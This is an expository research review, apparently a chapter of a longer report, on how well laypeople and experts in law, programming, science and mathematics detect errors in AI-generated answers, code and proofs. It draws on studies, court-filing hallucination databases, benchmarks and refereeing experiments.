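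Nobody assessed the accuracy of the advice, so it is unknown whether participants were wrong to prefer the AI's. A preference for longer answers can't explain their choice, since the AI's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. But the AI's answers were harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on an index where higher means harder, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Another possible reason is that three of the AI's 18 answers began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers removed those phrases only for the third experiment, where they would have revealed who wrote the answers.

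In that experiment, 110 new participants read the same answers and rated each from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely a lawyer). Their ratings gave an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen lawyer's answer higher than a randomly chosen AI answer, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. Participants could therefore tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. Under the usual assumptions, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3.

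This d′ measures how well people recognize the source of an answer, not how well they detect its errors. Someone who identifies GPT-4o's style every time could still believe all its answers, and noticing that an answer cites the wrong Act doesn't require recognizing its style.

### Lawyers and law students as graders

People with legal training don't always prefer a lawyer's work to a model's. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) gave the same consumer-law problem to a lawyer and five models (GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 2). Advanced law students then rated the anonymised work for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness. They scored the lawyer's letter of advice to the client below every model's.

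The "human expert" was a lawyer one year into practice, so the result covers only one junior lawyer's letter, as judged by students. The students praised its empathy but apparently missed the detail of the longer AI letters. More of them thought a human had written GPT-4's letter (55%) than thought so of the lawyer's letter (48%). The number of raters is uncertain because Hemrajani gives 50 but also reports that 18 raters made up that 55%, which implies a total of about 33.

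On legal research, the same students rated the human's answer highest on every measure. The task was to find at least five relevant Indian cases, and a manual check showed that every case the models supplied was either invented or inapplicable to the facts. The students noticed, and some commented that they had searched for a case and not found it. So their ratings matched the manual check on the task where they could look up the answer. The letter of advice could not be checked as easily, and the human's low score there may reflect a worse letter or just a shorter one.

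*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) used far more senior graders. It tested three models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate drafts a judgment on a made-up case and needs 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o then marked them too, and was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

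| Judgment written by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o would have passed them all with high marks. Their marks differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee found misapplied provisions and articles that don't exist and gave every model zero. On style and language, GPT-4o's marks for the two larger models were within a point of the committee's.

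The committee members admitted that the judgments seemed valid at first, and one remark about GPT-4.1's work was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They read carefully, under exam conditions and with a marking scheme, which a busy lawyer with a draft contract may not do. They also knew that an AI had written the texts, because the exam's secrecy rules prevented a blind comparison. The judges on the committee said this made no difference because the work was so far below the human candidates'. They may be right, but examiners who expect an AI to make mistakes will probably look harder for them.

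An LLM judge isn't always the lenient one. Aftahee and colleagues took questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group where lawyers answer the public, and had three licensed lawyers and Gemini 2.5 Pro score four models' Bengali answers to 50 of them. On a five-point scale the lawyers gave higher average marks than Gemini did to all four models. They also put GPT-4.1 Mini ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.25 to 3.96, while the LLM judge had Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly in front, with no significant difference between them. (The judge and the model it ranked first are both Google's.)

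The lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 Mini more for its writing than for its accuracy. Its advantage was large for clarity, about half that size for completeness, and small for factual accuracy.

In *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), a final-year law student and a researcher with a law doctorate graded 100 AI-written statements of EU law. They gave nearly all of them good marks, so the study offers little evidence on how well raters catch errors. They rated statements drawn from well-known cases above those from recent ones, but the model GPT-OSS showed no such difference when it graded the same statements.

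None of these studies planted errors and counted how many the lawyers found, and none compared lawyers with laypeople on the same answers. They therefore provide no detection rates for law comparable to those the *MedHalu* figures imply for clear health questions, roughly 78% for experts and 59% for laypeople. Lawyers are probably better than laypeople at spotting misstated rules by a similar margin, but that is a guess based on the medical results.

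### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about such filings. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

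Many of the people responsible are lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that among 1,058 US cases in June 2026, about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved attorneys. An October count by the software vendor Vaquill found a similar share, with a lawyer involved in 587 of 1,492 US entries (39%). There doesn't seem to be a comparable worldwide percentage, though Hicks writes that most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer.

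A senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory".

A lawyer needs about a minute to find out whether a case exists, and no special knowledge of the subject. The lawyers in the database had the training and access to the records, and evidently skipped the check or did it badly. Their expertise was no help, because an invented citation gives a reader nothing to be suspicious of. (Specialist legal research tools also make mistakes of this kind, so buying one doesn't remove the need to check.)

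The 40% does not measure how careful lawyers are. Charlotin notes that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. A case is included only after somebody has noticed the problem and a court has written about it, and US cases are easier to find because American court records are more accessible. The database can't be used to calculate how often lawyers catch fake citations, because it includes some of the ones they missed but none that they looked up and deleted.

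The same goes for trends. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, and reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Some of the decline may reflect a delay in adding cases. Bloomberg Government's earlier article, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, put the total at 712, about 90% of them from 2025. Robert's figures imply about 940 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin has probably kept adding older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow too. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

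Searching for the case name also misses many errors. Fabricated citations are the most common type in the database, but Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent types. In those, the case is real but the brief is wrong about its contents.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in Delaware in which the defendants complained that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

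To catch that kind of error, a rater has to read the decision and understand what it held, so legal training should start to matter here. If newer models invent fewer cases but keep misdescribing real ones, a quick search will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes, and more will depend on lawyers reading the cases they cite.

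## Programming: reading code and running it

A programmer can check whether a function works by running it and looking at the output, usually within seconds, while a lawyer has to read a decision to know whether it supports a brief. Medicine has no check this quick and easy, since nobody would test the advice on dietary fat by trying it on a patient.

Running code only shows what it does on the inputs someone tried. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed programmers a short function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. They also showed them an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks some rule. A language model had written it incorrectly. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two elements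 and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the mistake.

Running the assertion on those two lists exposes the mistake. But neither of the two worked examples in the function's documentation has a repeat in the first list, so a programmer who tried only those would see the assertion pass.

### What a run can do for people with little skill

Good tests can make up for some missing skill. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory C course who used GPT-4o-mini to write code. Whenever the model's code passed the hidden tests, the software tried to replace it with a version containing a subtle bug. The students saw which test had failed and could either edit the code or ask the model again. After a planted bug, they edited the code more often than after a failure caused by their own prompt,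 and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. Beginners would probably miss many such bugs from reading the code alone. According to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study by Zi and colleagues found that entry-level students understood model-written code only 32% of the time. In the C course, the failed test had already shown students that the code was wrong and on which input, so they mostly had to repair it.

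People who can't program have less evidence for judging AI-generated code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a model's analyses of sales data. The participants saw a plain-language account of the method and results, but not the code. The model had revised its code until it ran without errors, so a clean run was no evidence that the analysis was sound.

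In one task the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although spotting this takes marketing knowledge and no programming. Every task included a note that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

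In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, presented at the CHI conference in 2024, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They checked the responses against the forum's accepted answers and documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's responses. This figure is out of date because current models are far better at programming.

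Of the wrong answers, 54% showed a misunderstanding of the question or a concept in it, 36% contained factual errors and 28% contained code that didn't work. (Some answers had more than one kind of error.) Running the code exposes only the last kind directly. The rater still has to notice when working code solves a different problem.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. They could run code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow, and all of them tested at least one answer. They still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time.

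Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong, so they preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer about 27% of the time overall. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so someone choosing among its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time.

These figures are rough. The study had only 56 pairs of ratings, and the exact percentages in the paper (39.34% and 34.82%) don't match any whole-number count out of 56 or fewer, so they may be averages. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and overlooking errors in it, but a sample this small could reveal only a very large effect.

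### Reading code with more or less experience

Kaufman and Murali's experiment is much larger, with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions in an online survey, at about two minutes per assertion. They caught 49.0% of the wrong assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of about 26%. Their d′ was roughly 0.6, not much better than the 0.51 of the imaginary layperson in the first section.

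Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how much having written code helps people find errors in it. Their 35 participants were students, academics and developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both and in a third program they hadn't seen. They had no outside resources and no fixed time limit.

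| Code | Planted errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The last row is closest to a rater's situation, since raters usually judge code someone else produced. Even there, participants did better than those in Kaufman and Murali, but they knew that every program contained errors, and the errors were slips such as a flipped condition or a number off by one. On the unseen code, 17 of their 134 marks were not on planted errors.

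In this experiment, each extra point that participants gave themselves for programming ability, on a scale from 1 to 5, went with about 37% less time per error found. Among participants who rated themselves equally, each extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more time, though with 35 people this may be a quirk of the sample.

Neither study recruited beginners and senior engineers as separate groups and gave them the same code under the same time limit. The functions were also short, textbook-like exercises, where a senior engineer's knowledge of how large systems fail is of little use. So these results are weak evidence about experience in real code review, which involves harder material. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed change to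 some code. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, while a label saying that a human or an AI had written the change made no clear difference. (Developers who train models on the approval of hurried programmers may therefore reward code that only looks right, a problem for a later section.)

### Security flaws

Security flaws are especially likely to go unnoticed when someone runs the code, because the program does what its user wants and the flaw appears only when somebody attacks it. In one coding session in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an AI wrote code for updating user profiles in a web application. The code took the user's identity from the submitted request instead of the login session, so an attacker could change another person's profile by putting that person's ID in the request. A developer who tested the code on their own profile would see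 it work.

One participant spotted this security problem immediately. Another asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it raised a kind of attack the participant hadn't considered. They were the only two in 14 sessions who caught security problems the task hadn't mentioned. The rest either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

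Such flaws are common in code that works. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents, which are models that can edit and run code on their own, on 186 tasks from real open-source projects. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the ordinary tests on 57% of the tasks but produced a solution that was also secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. The share in everyday code is probably lower, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that a human programmer had once solved insecurely. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that on BaxBench, a test of complete web application backends, attackers could exploit about half of the working programs.

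Users of AI assistants may not suspect that their code is insecure. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

### Maintainers and code that passes its tests

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into it, so they know its code and conventions very well. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that grades each solution by running tests, and 265 of them had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written the patches they reviewed.

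Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. To adjust, METR had them also review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR would count that as half the human level. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted only a third to a half as many AI patches as passed the tests.

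The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the code was badly written (for example, verbose or out of line with the project's standards), it broke other code in the project, or it didn't fix the original problem. They knew the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, which gave them some reason to assume the code worked, but they still found faults in how it worked that no test covered. The mix of reasons varied by model. METR found that the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and that GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

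A rejection doesn't always mean that a maintainer found a bug. Maintainers also rejected 32% of human patches, which shows that they disagree about what is good enough or that standards have since changed. They didn't have the automated checks they normally use. The AI had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so maintainers may well reject a smaller share of AI patches today.

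(An earlier METR comparison is not a good check on this trend. METR's own staff did the reviewing, of one model's work on 18 tasks, and those involved far larger changes.)

Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests written to check one particular fix can be too strict and reject a different, valid one. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. At least in this benchmark, the tests wrongly passed many more patches than they wrongly rejected.

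Reviewers' decisions outside such studies are harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 717 changes proposed by coding agents and concluded that acceptance alone is a poor measure of an agent's work, because projects also reject changes for workflow reasons. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which many such changes received no human review.

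*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one firm followed an AI-written change with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. They also followed it with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. This is some evidence that reviewers were not letting through a lot of bad code, but it is weak because the study looked only at fixes by the same author within two weeks, and a security flaw can stay hidden for much longer.

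### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that in its annual developer survey for 2025, more developers used AI tools and fewer trusted the output. ADTmag (2026) reports that 29% trusted the tools' accuracy, down from 40%, based on 49,009 responses. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) gives 33% for the same survey. According to The Decoder, 46% of respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy. Among the most experienced developers, 20% "highly" distrusted AI and 3% strongly trusted it. Strong trust was also 3% among all respondents, so experience made no visible difference to that answer. The respondents chose to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, and may not represent developers in general.

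A developer who distrusts everything an AI writes objects more often to both bad and good code, which lowers the criterion but leaves d′ unchanged. Distrust could still help if it makes people check more. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI's changes than a human's, and for AI code they more often relied on working through critical cases themselves.

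But people with more experience don't necessarily check in better ways. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals, and all three groups recognised that AI code has flaws. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists who program. The less experienced had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, and this reversed at about four years of experience, but checking methods hardly changed with experience. More than half said they ran the code, a check that the faulty profile page would have passed.

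## Science and mathematics: what specialists catch that capable outsiders miss

Highly educated people who are good at research can fail to answer questions outside their field, even when they can search the web. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards a doctorate wrote questions in their own fields. A specialist in the same field answered and criticised each question, the writer revised it, and a second specialist answered the new version. Three people with similar qualifications in other fields then tried to answer it, using anything online except AI assistants and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong.

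Across 546 questions, specialists answered 65% correctly and outsiders 34%. With four options, guessing gives 25%. If everyone who didn't know an answer picked at random, the share of answers a group really knew is

$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{1 - 0.25},$$

where p is the share it got right. That gives about 53% for specialists and 12% for outsiders. (Specialists later recognised some of their errors as plain slips, and without those they would have scored 74%.) The gap was widest in chemistry, at 72% against 31%, and narrowest in biology, at 67% against 43%.

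GPQA tests whether people can find an answer, which is a little different from whether they can judge one. Judging can be easier, because an outsider can look up the claims in the reasoning behind a proposed answer. But an outsider who has searched for half an hour without finding the right answer has little to compare a model's answer with.

Models have since overtaken the specialists. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 93% for GPT-5.2 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so newer models have little left to gain. Specialists scored 81% on the same subset, and even that flatters them, because Rein and colleagues chose the questions partly for the specialists' success on them. If the model's mistakes and the specialists' are independent, then whenever only one of the two is right, it is the model about three times in four. So a specialist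 who disagrees with a recent model on a question like these is probably wrong. (This assumes that the answer key is correct, and expert-written keys contain errors of their own, as a later section describes.)

### Students checking physics solutions

On easier questions, a rater with some training can work out the answer and compare it with the AI's. Deutsch and Oca tested this with 38 engineering students in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026). Each student judged four short GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice problems, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. The students weren't supposed to use AI tools.

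The survey used errors that GPT-5.1 had made. Deutsch and Oca had run the model 100 times on each of 46 questions from two standard tests of basic physics concepts. The model saw each question as a screenshot and could reply only with a letter. It was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. For the survey, they picked one question from each test that it usually got wrong in the same way.

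| Solution | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics, correct | 4 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 12 of 38 |

The students had a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 21%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. That is far above the 0.6 of the programmers who judged assertions, and above the hypothetical expert's 1.68. The students' criterion was about −0.3, so they were somewhat too ready to object.

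The format probably explains much of the high score. A student who solves the problem and gets B knows that C is wrong without finding the flaw in the model's reasoning. The questions were also introductory, and every student had taken a relevant course. Some may have taken only mechanics, which might be why so many rejected the correct solution in electricity and magnetism. The study included only two wrong solutions and no participants without physics training, so it can't show how much the coursework helped.

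Most students said they were highly confident, whether or not they were right. Those who used AI more often tended to get fewer of the four judgements right (a correlation of −0.36), as did those who were surer of their ability to spot AI errors (−0.30, which could easily be chance). Since 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, the heavy users may have been worse at physics or too suspicious, rather than more gullible.

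### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Most scientific questions are not multiple-choice, and *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended answers. The raters were scientists, most of them at NASA's Langley Research Center, who asked questions about papers they had written themselves. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, which received passages from the papers along with each question. Current models would make fewer errors on this task.

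In the first phase, two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. From these comments the team drew up a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and misread questions. A language-model developer on the team labelled the same comments, and the labels differed. One answer about testing a microphone array left out the main test, from which the engineers had learned most of their lessons. The scientist's label included a chronological error, while the developer recorded only that crucial information was missing. The developer had already read the scientist's complaint, so this doesn't show what an outsider would have noticed alone.

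Ten more scientists, with 10 to 45 years of experience, then each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. They thought aloud and criticised the answers freely on first reading, then reviewed them again using a checklist based on the error patterns.

| Error | Scientists who reported it unprompted | Scientists who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
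| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented or garbled citations | 1 | 8 |

The errors in the top rows contradicted something the scientists knew. One had asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", and the model's answer didn't account for the fact that the system engages only in a crash, which is not nominal operation. Another had asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of their properties instead. Nearly everything in the answer was true, so a reader who didn't know how the optics are made might have been satisfied with it.

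An outsider could have caught parts of other errors. In the first phase, the model explained "BVI noise", a term from helicopter acoustics, as "Boundary Value Problem". Anyone can see that the initials don't match. But the answer then discussed the wrong kind of sound source, and only someone who knew that BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, and how that interaction makes noise, would notice.

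Checking citations needed no such knowledge. At first, only one of the ten scientists set out to check them, and another noticed a problem because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found faulty citations according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. Like the lawyers who filed invented cases, these scientists could have looked the references up in minutes, but most didn't think to. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, since the scientists were also reading the answers for a second time and no group reread them without it. The table also doesn't show what share of the errors they found, because it counts scientists rather than errors, and nobody knows how many errors all ten missed.

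### Refereeing research proofs

Research proofs are hard for outsiders to check, even though a proof should in principle contain all of its own evidence. They skip steps that specialists consider standard and rely on results from other papers, so the reader has to know which steps really are standard and what those papers prove.

For *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians released ten questions from their research whose answers they had not yet published, and posted the answers in encrypted form. OpenAI posted its model's attempts at all ten on 14 February. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six had "a high chance of being correct". On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five such attempts, because the company had changed its mind about problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary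 and other mathematicians' analysis.

A wrong proof got past OpenAI's researchers, who had feedback from outside experts, and they took up to six days to concede the error. Scientific American reports that experts began to question several other credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers released the answers. That suggests many readers couldn't tell a good proof from a bad one until they had a correct solution to compare it with, although some mathematicians had pointed to possible gaps earlier.

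*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which was formally graded. Four AI systems attempted ten new problems, and 30 specialists refereed the results. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. The editors rated 5 of the 39 proofs essentially flawless, judged that 12 needed minor revisions and 3 needed major ones, and rejected 19.

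The referees repeatedly found proofs that covered the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes calling it a "standard argument". This pattern is especially likely to mislead capable outsiders, because the steps they can follow will be correct and the gap is likely to be in the step they can't.

In one problem, the systems had to determine whether a certain randomly driven equation can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof cited a theorem as if it held at every point, but the theorem guarantees the property only at almost every point, so a negligible set of exceptions may remain. The problem was difficult because of those exceptions. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing the error.

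Some errors were easier for non-specialists to check. On a geometry problem by the mathematician Larry Guth, the same model's answer quoted a theorem almost identical to the one the model had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, which contains no such theorem. Anyone who could read the theorem's statement could have found this error by checking the paper.

Specialists also noticed a missing citation. Several solutions to a problem about Möbius bands copied the structure of Richard Schwartz's recent paper, down to its labels for points, and one cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, whose identity Abouzaid and colleagues say readers can guess, called the omission "pretty shocking". That proof was mathematically correct, so a referee who didn't know Schwartz's paper would have had little to object to.

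Even the specialists had trouble judging some proofs. A solution about matroids (abstract models of independence) relied on a "fact" supposedly in the literature. The referees established that it isn't there, spent a long time trying to prove it themselves, and concluded that it is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They then debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. Another study, *RMA* (2026), let its expert graders mark a judgement as inconclusive when they couldn't establish a specialised claim with reasonable confidence.

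All of this work treats the referees' verdict as the ground truth, so nobody can calculate how many errors the referees missed. They could have missed some. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which tests AI systems that check proofs, most of the "false negatives" recorded against the stronger models turned out to be mistakes in the dataset's labels.

AI graders don't yet replace specialists either. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. The system's own checker had credited both of those weak proofs, and a separate jury of models later did the same. Both AI assessments were too generous, much as GPT-4o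 was with the Polish judgments.

Careful human grading is slow. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking solutions. Each grader marked only problems in their own area and had to point out where each error was.

Errors are becoming rarer. In the third round, in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 new problems, and ProofCouncil, academic software that calls several models and checks their work, solved 9 (First Proof, 2026). Thirty reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They judged the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. More of the specialists' objections therefore concern things other than correctness. The count of solved problems still depends on human judgment, because a solution passed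 if the referees' average correctness score reached 0.5 (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can do this step instead of a referee. In Lean, the most widely used software for this, a mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A complete Lean proof can't cite a theorem that doesn't exist or use "almost everywhere" as if it meant "everywhere", because the program would reject that line. The result doesn't depend on the expertise of the person running the check. Unlike a test run of a program, a formal proof also covers every case in the theorem.

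Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems had no answer key, but a model solves one only by proving or disproving it in Lean, which checks the proof automatically, so no referee had to read hundreds of pages of failed attempts. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other systems solved none.

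Ordinary written proofs still need the slower kind of checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems at once in early October 2026, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) adds that all three withdrawals came within 24 hours and that a single wrong sign had spread through two dependent proofs. A complete Lean check would catch such an error, so these proofs presumably didn't have one.

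Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that the formal theorem is the one people wanted. For example, 3 minus 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers. A formal statement that overlooks this can be much easier to prove than the original problem, or can be about something else altogether. So someone who knows both the field and Lean has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. This is much less work than refereeing the proof, since the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

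Such mismatches occur on Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point AI agents at more than 45,000 open problems. The site accepts proofs that pass a mechanical check. Number 10's *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that reviewers have classified many of the accepted entries as addressing the wrong question, and that thousands more need further review. Models writing in plain English can make the same mistake. In Abouzaid and colleagues' experiment, one system proved a weaker theorem than the one assigned, and the weaker theorem followed from standard facts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI proof checkers on these proofs and added a separate step to check whether each proof addressed the assigned problem.

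### Credit and meaning

A correct proof of the right statement may still not be new, and a proof checker would not detect that. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard database of these problems, hadn't known about those papers, but he called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it.

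Recognising where an idea comes from takes a specialist. After OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick from two of the papers that the solutions drew on, one he wrote with Sabine Braun and the other an extension by Hannah Alpert. The trick replaces a geometric object with a related one from the theory of dynamical systems. Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that it appears in two solutions to very different problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative". If those proofs had been formalised, an outsider could have verified them in Lean without being able to spot the shared trick or judge the solutions' creativity.

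In the experiment that Abouzaid and colleagues ran, referees raised concerns about credit even for proofs they found correct. Under the grading rules, a comprehensible and correct proof couldn't be rated below "minor revisions" however bad its citations, so three of the Möbius-band solutions got that rating despite borrowing without proper credit. Abouzaid and colleagues say the same borrowing would have counted as plagiarism in a human's submission. On a problem in computability theory, referees faulted two correct solutions for not mentioning earlier work by the mathematician Turetsky, and one referee thought it reasonably likely that the systems had drawn on it. A proof checker can't detect missing credit because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

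The referees also judged whether a correct proof helps anyone understand the result. On a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, all three found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution correct and complete, but one wrote that it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The task in a combinatorics problem was to find what a certain family of numbers counts. Three systems gave different correct answers, and the referees found each a little contrived or unnatural.

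## What a persuasive wrong answer does to an expert's judgement

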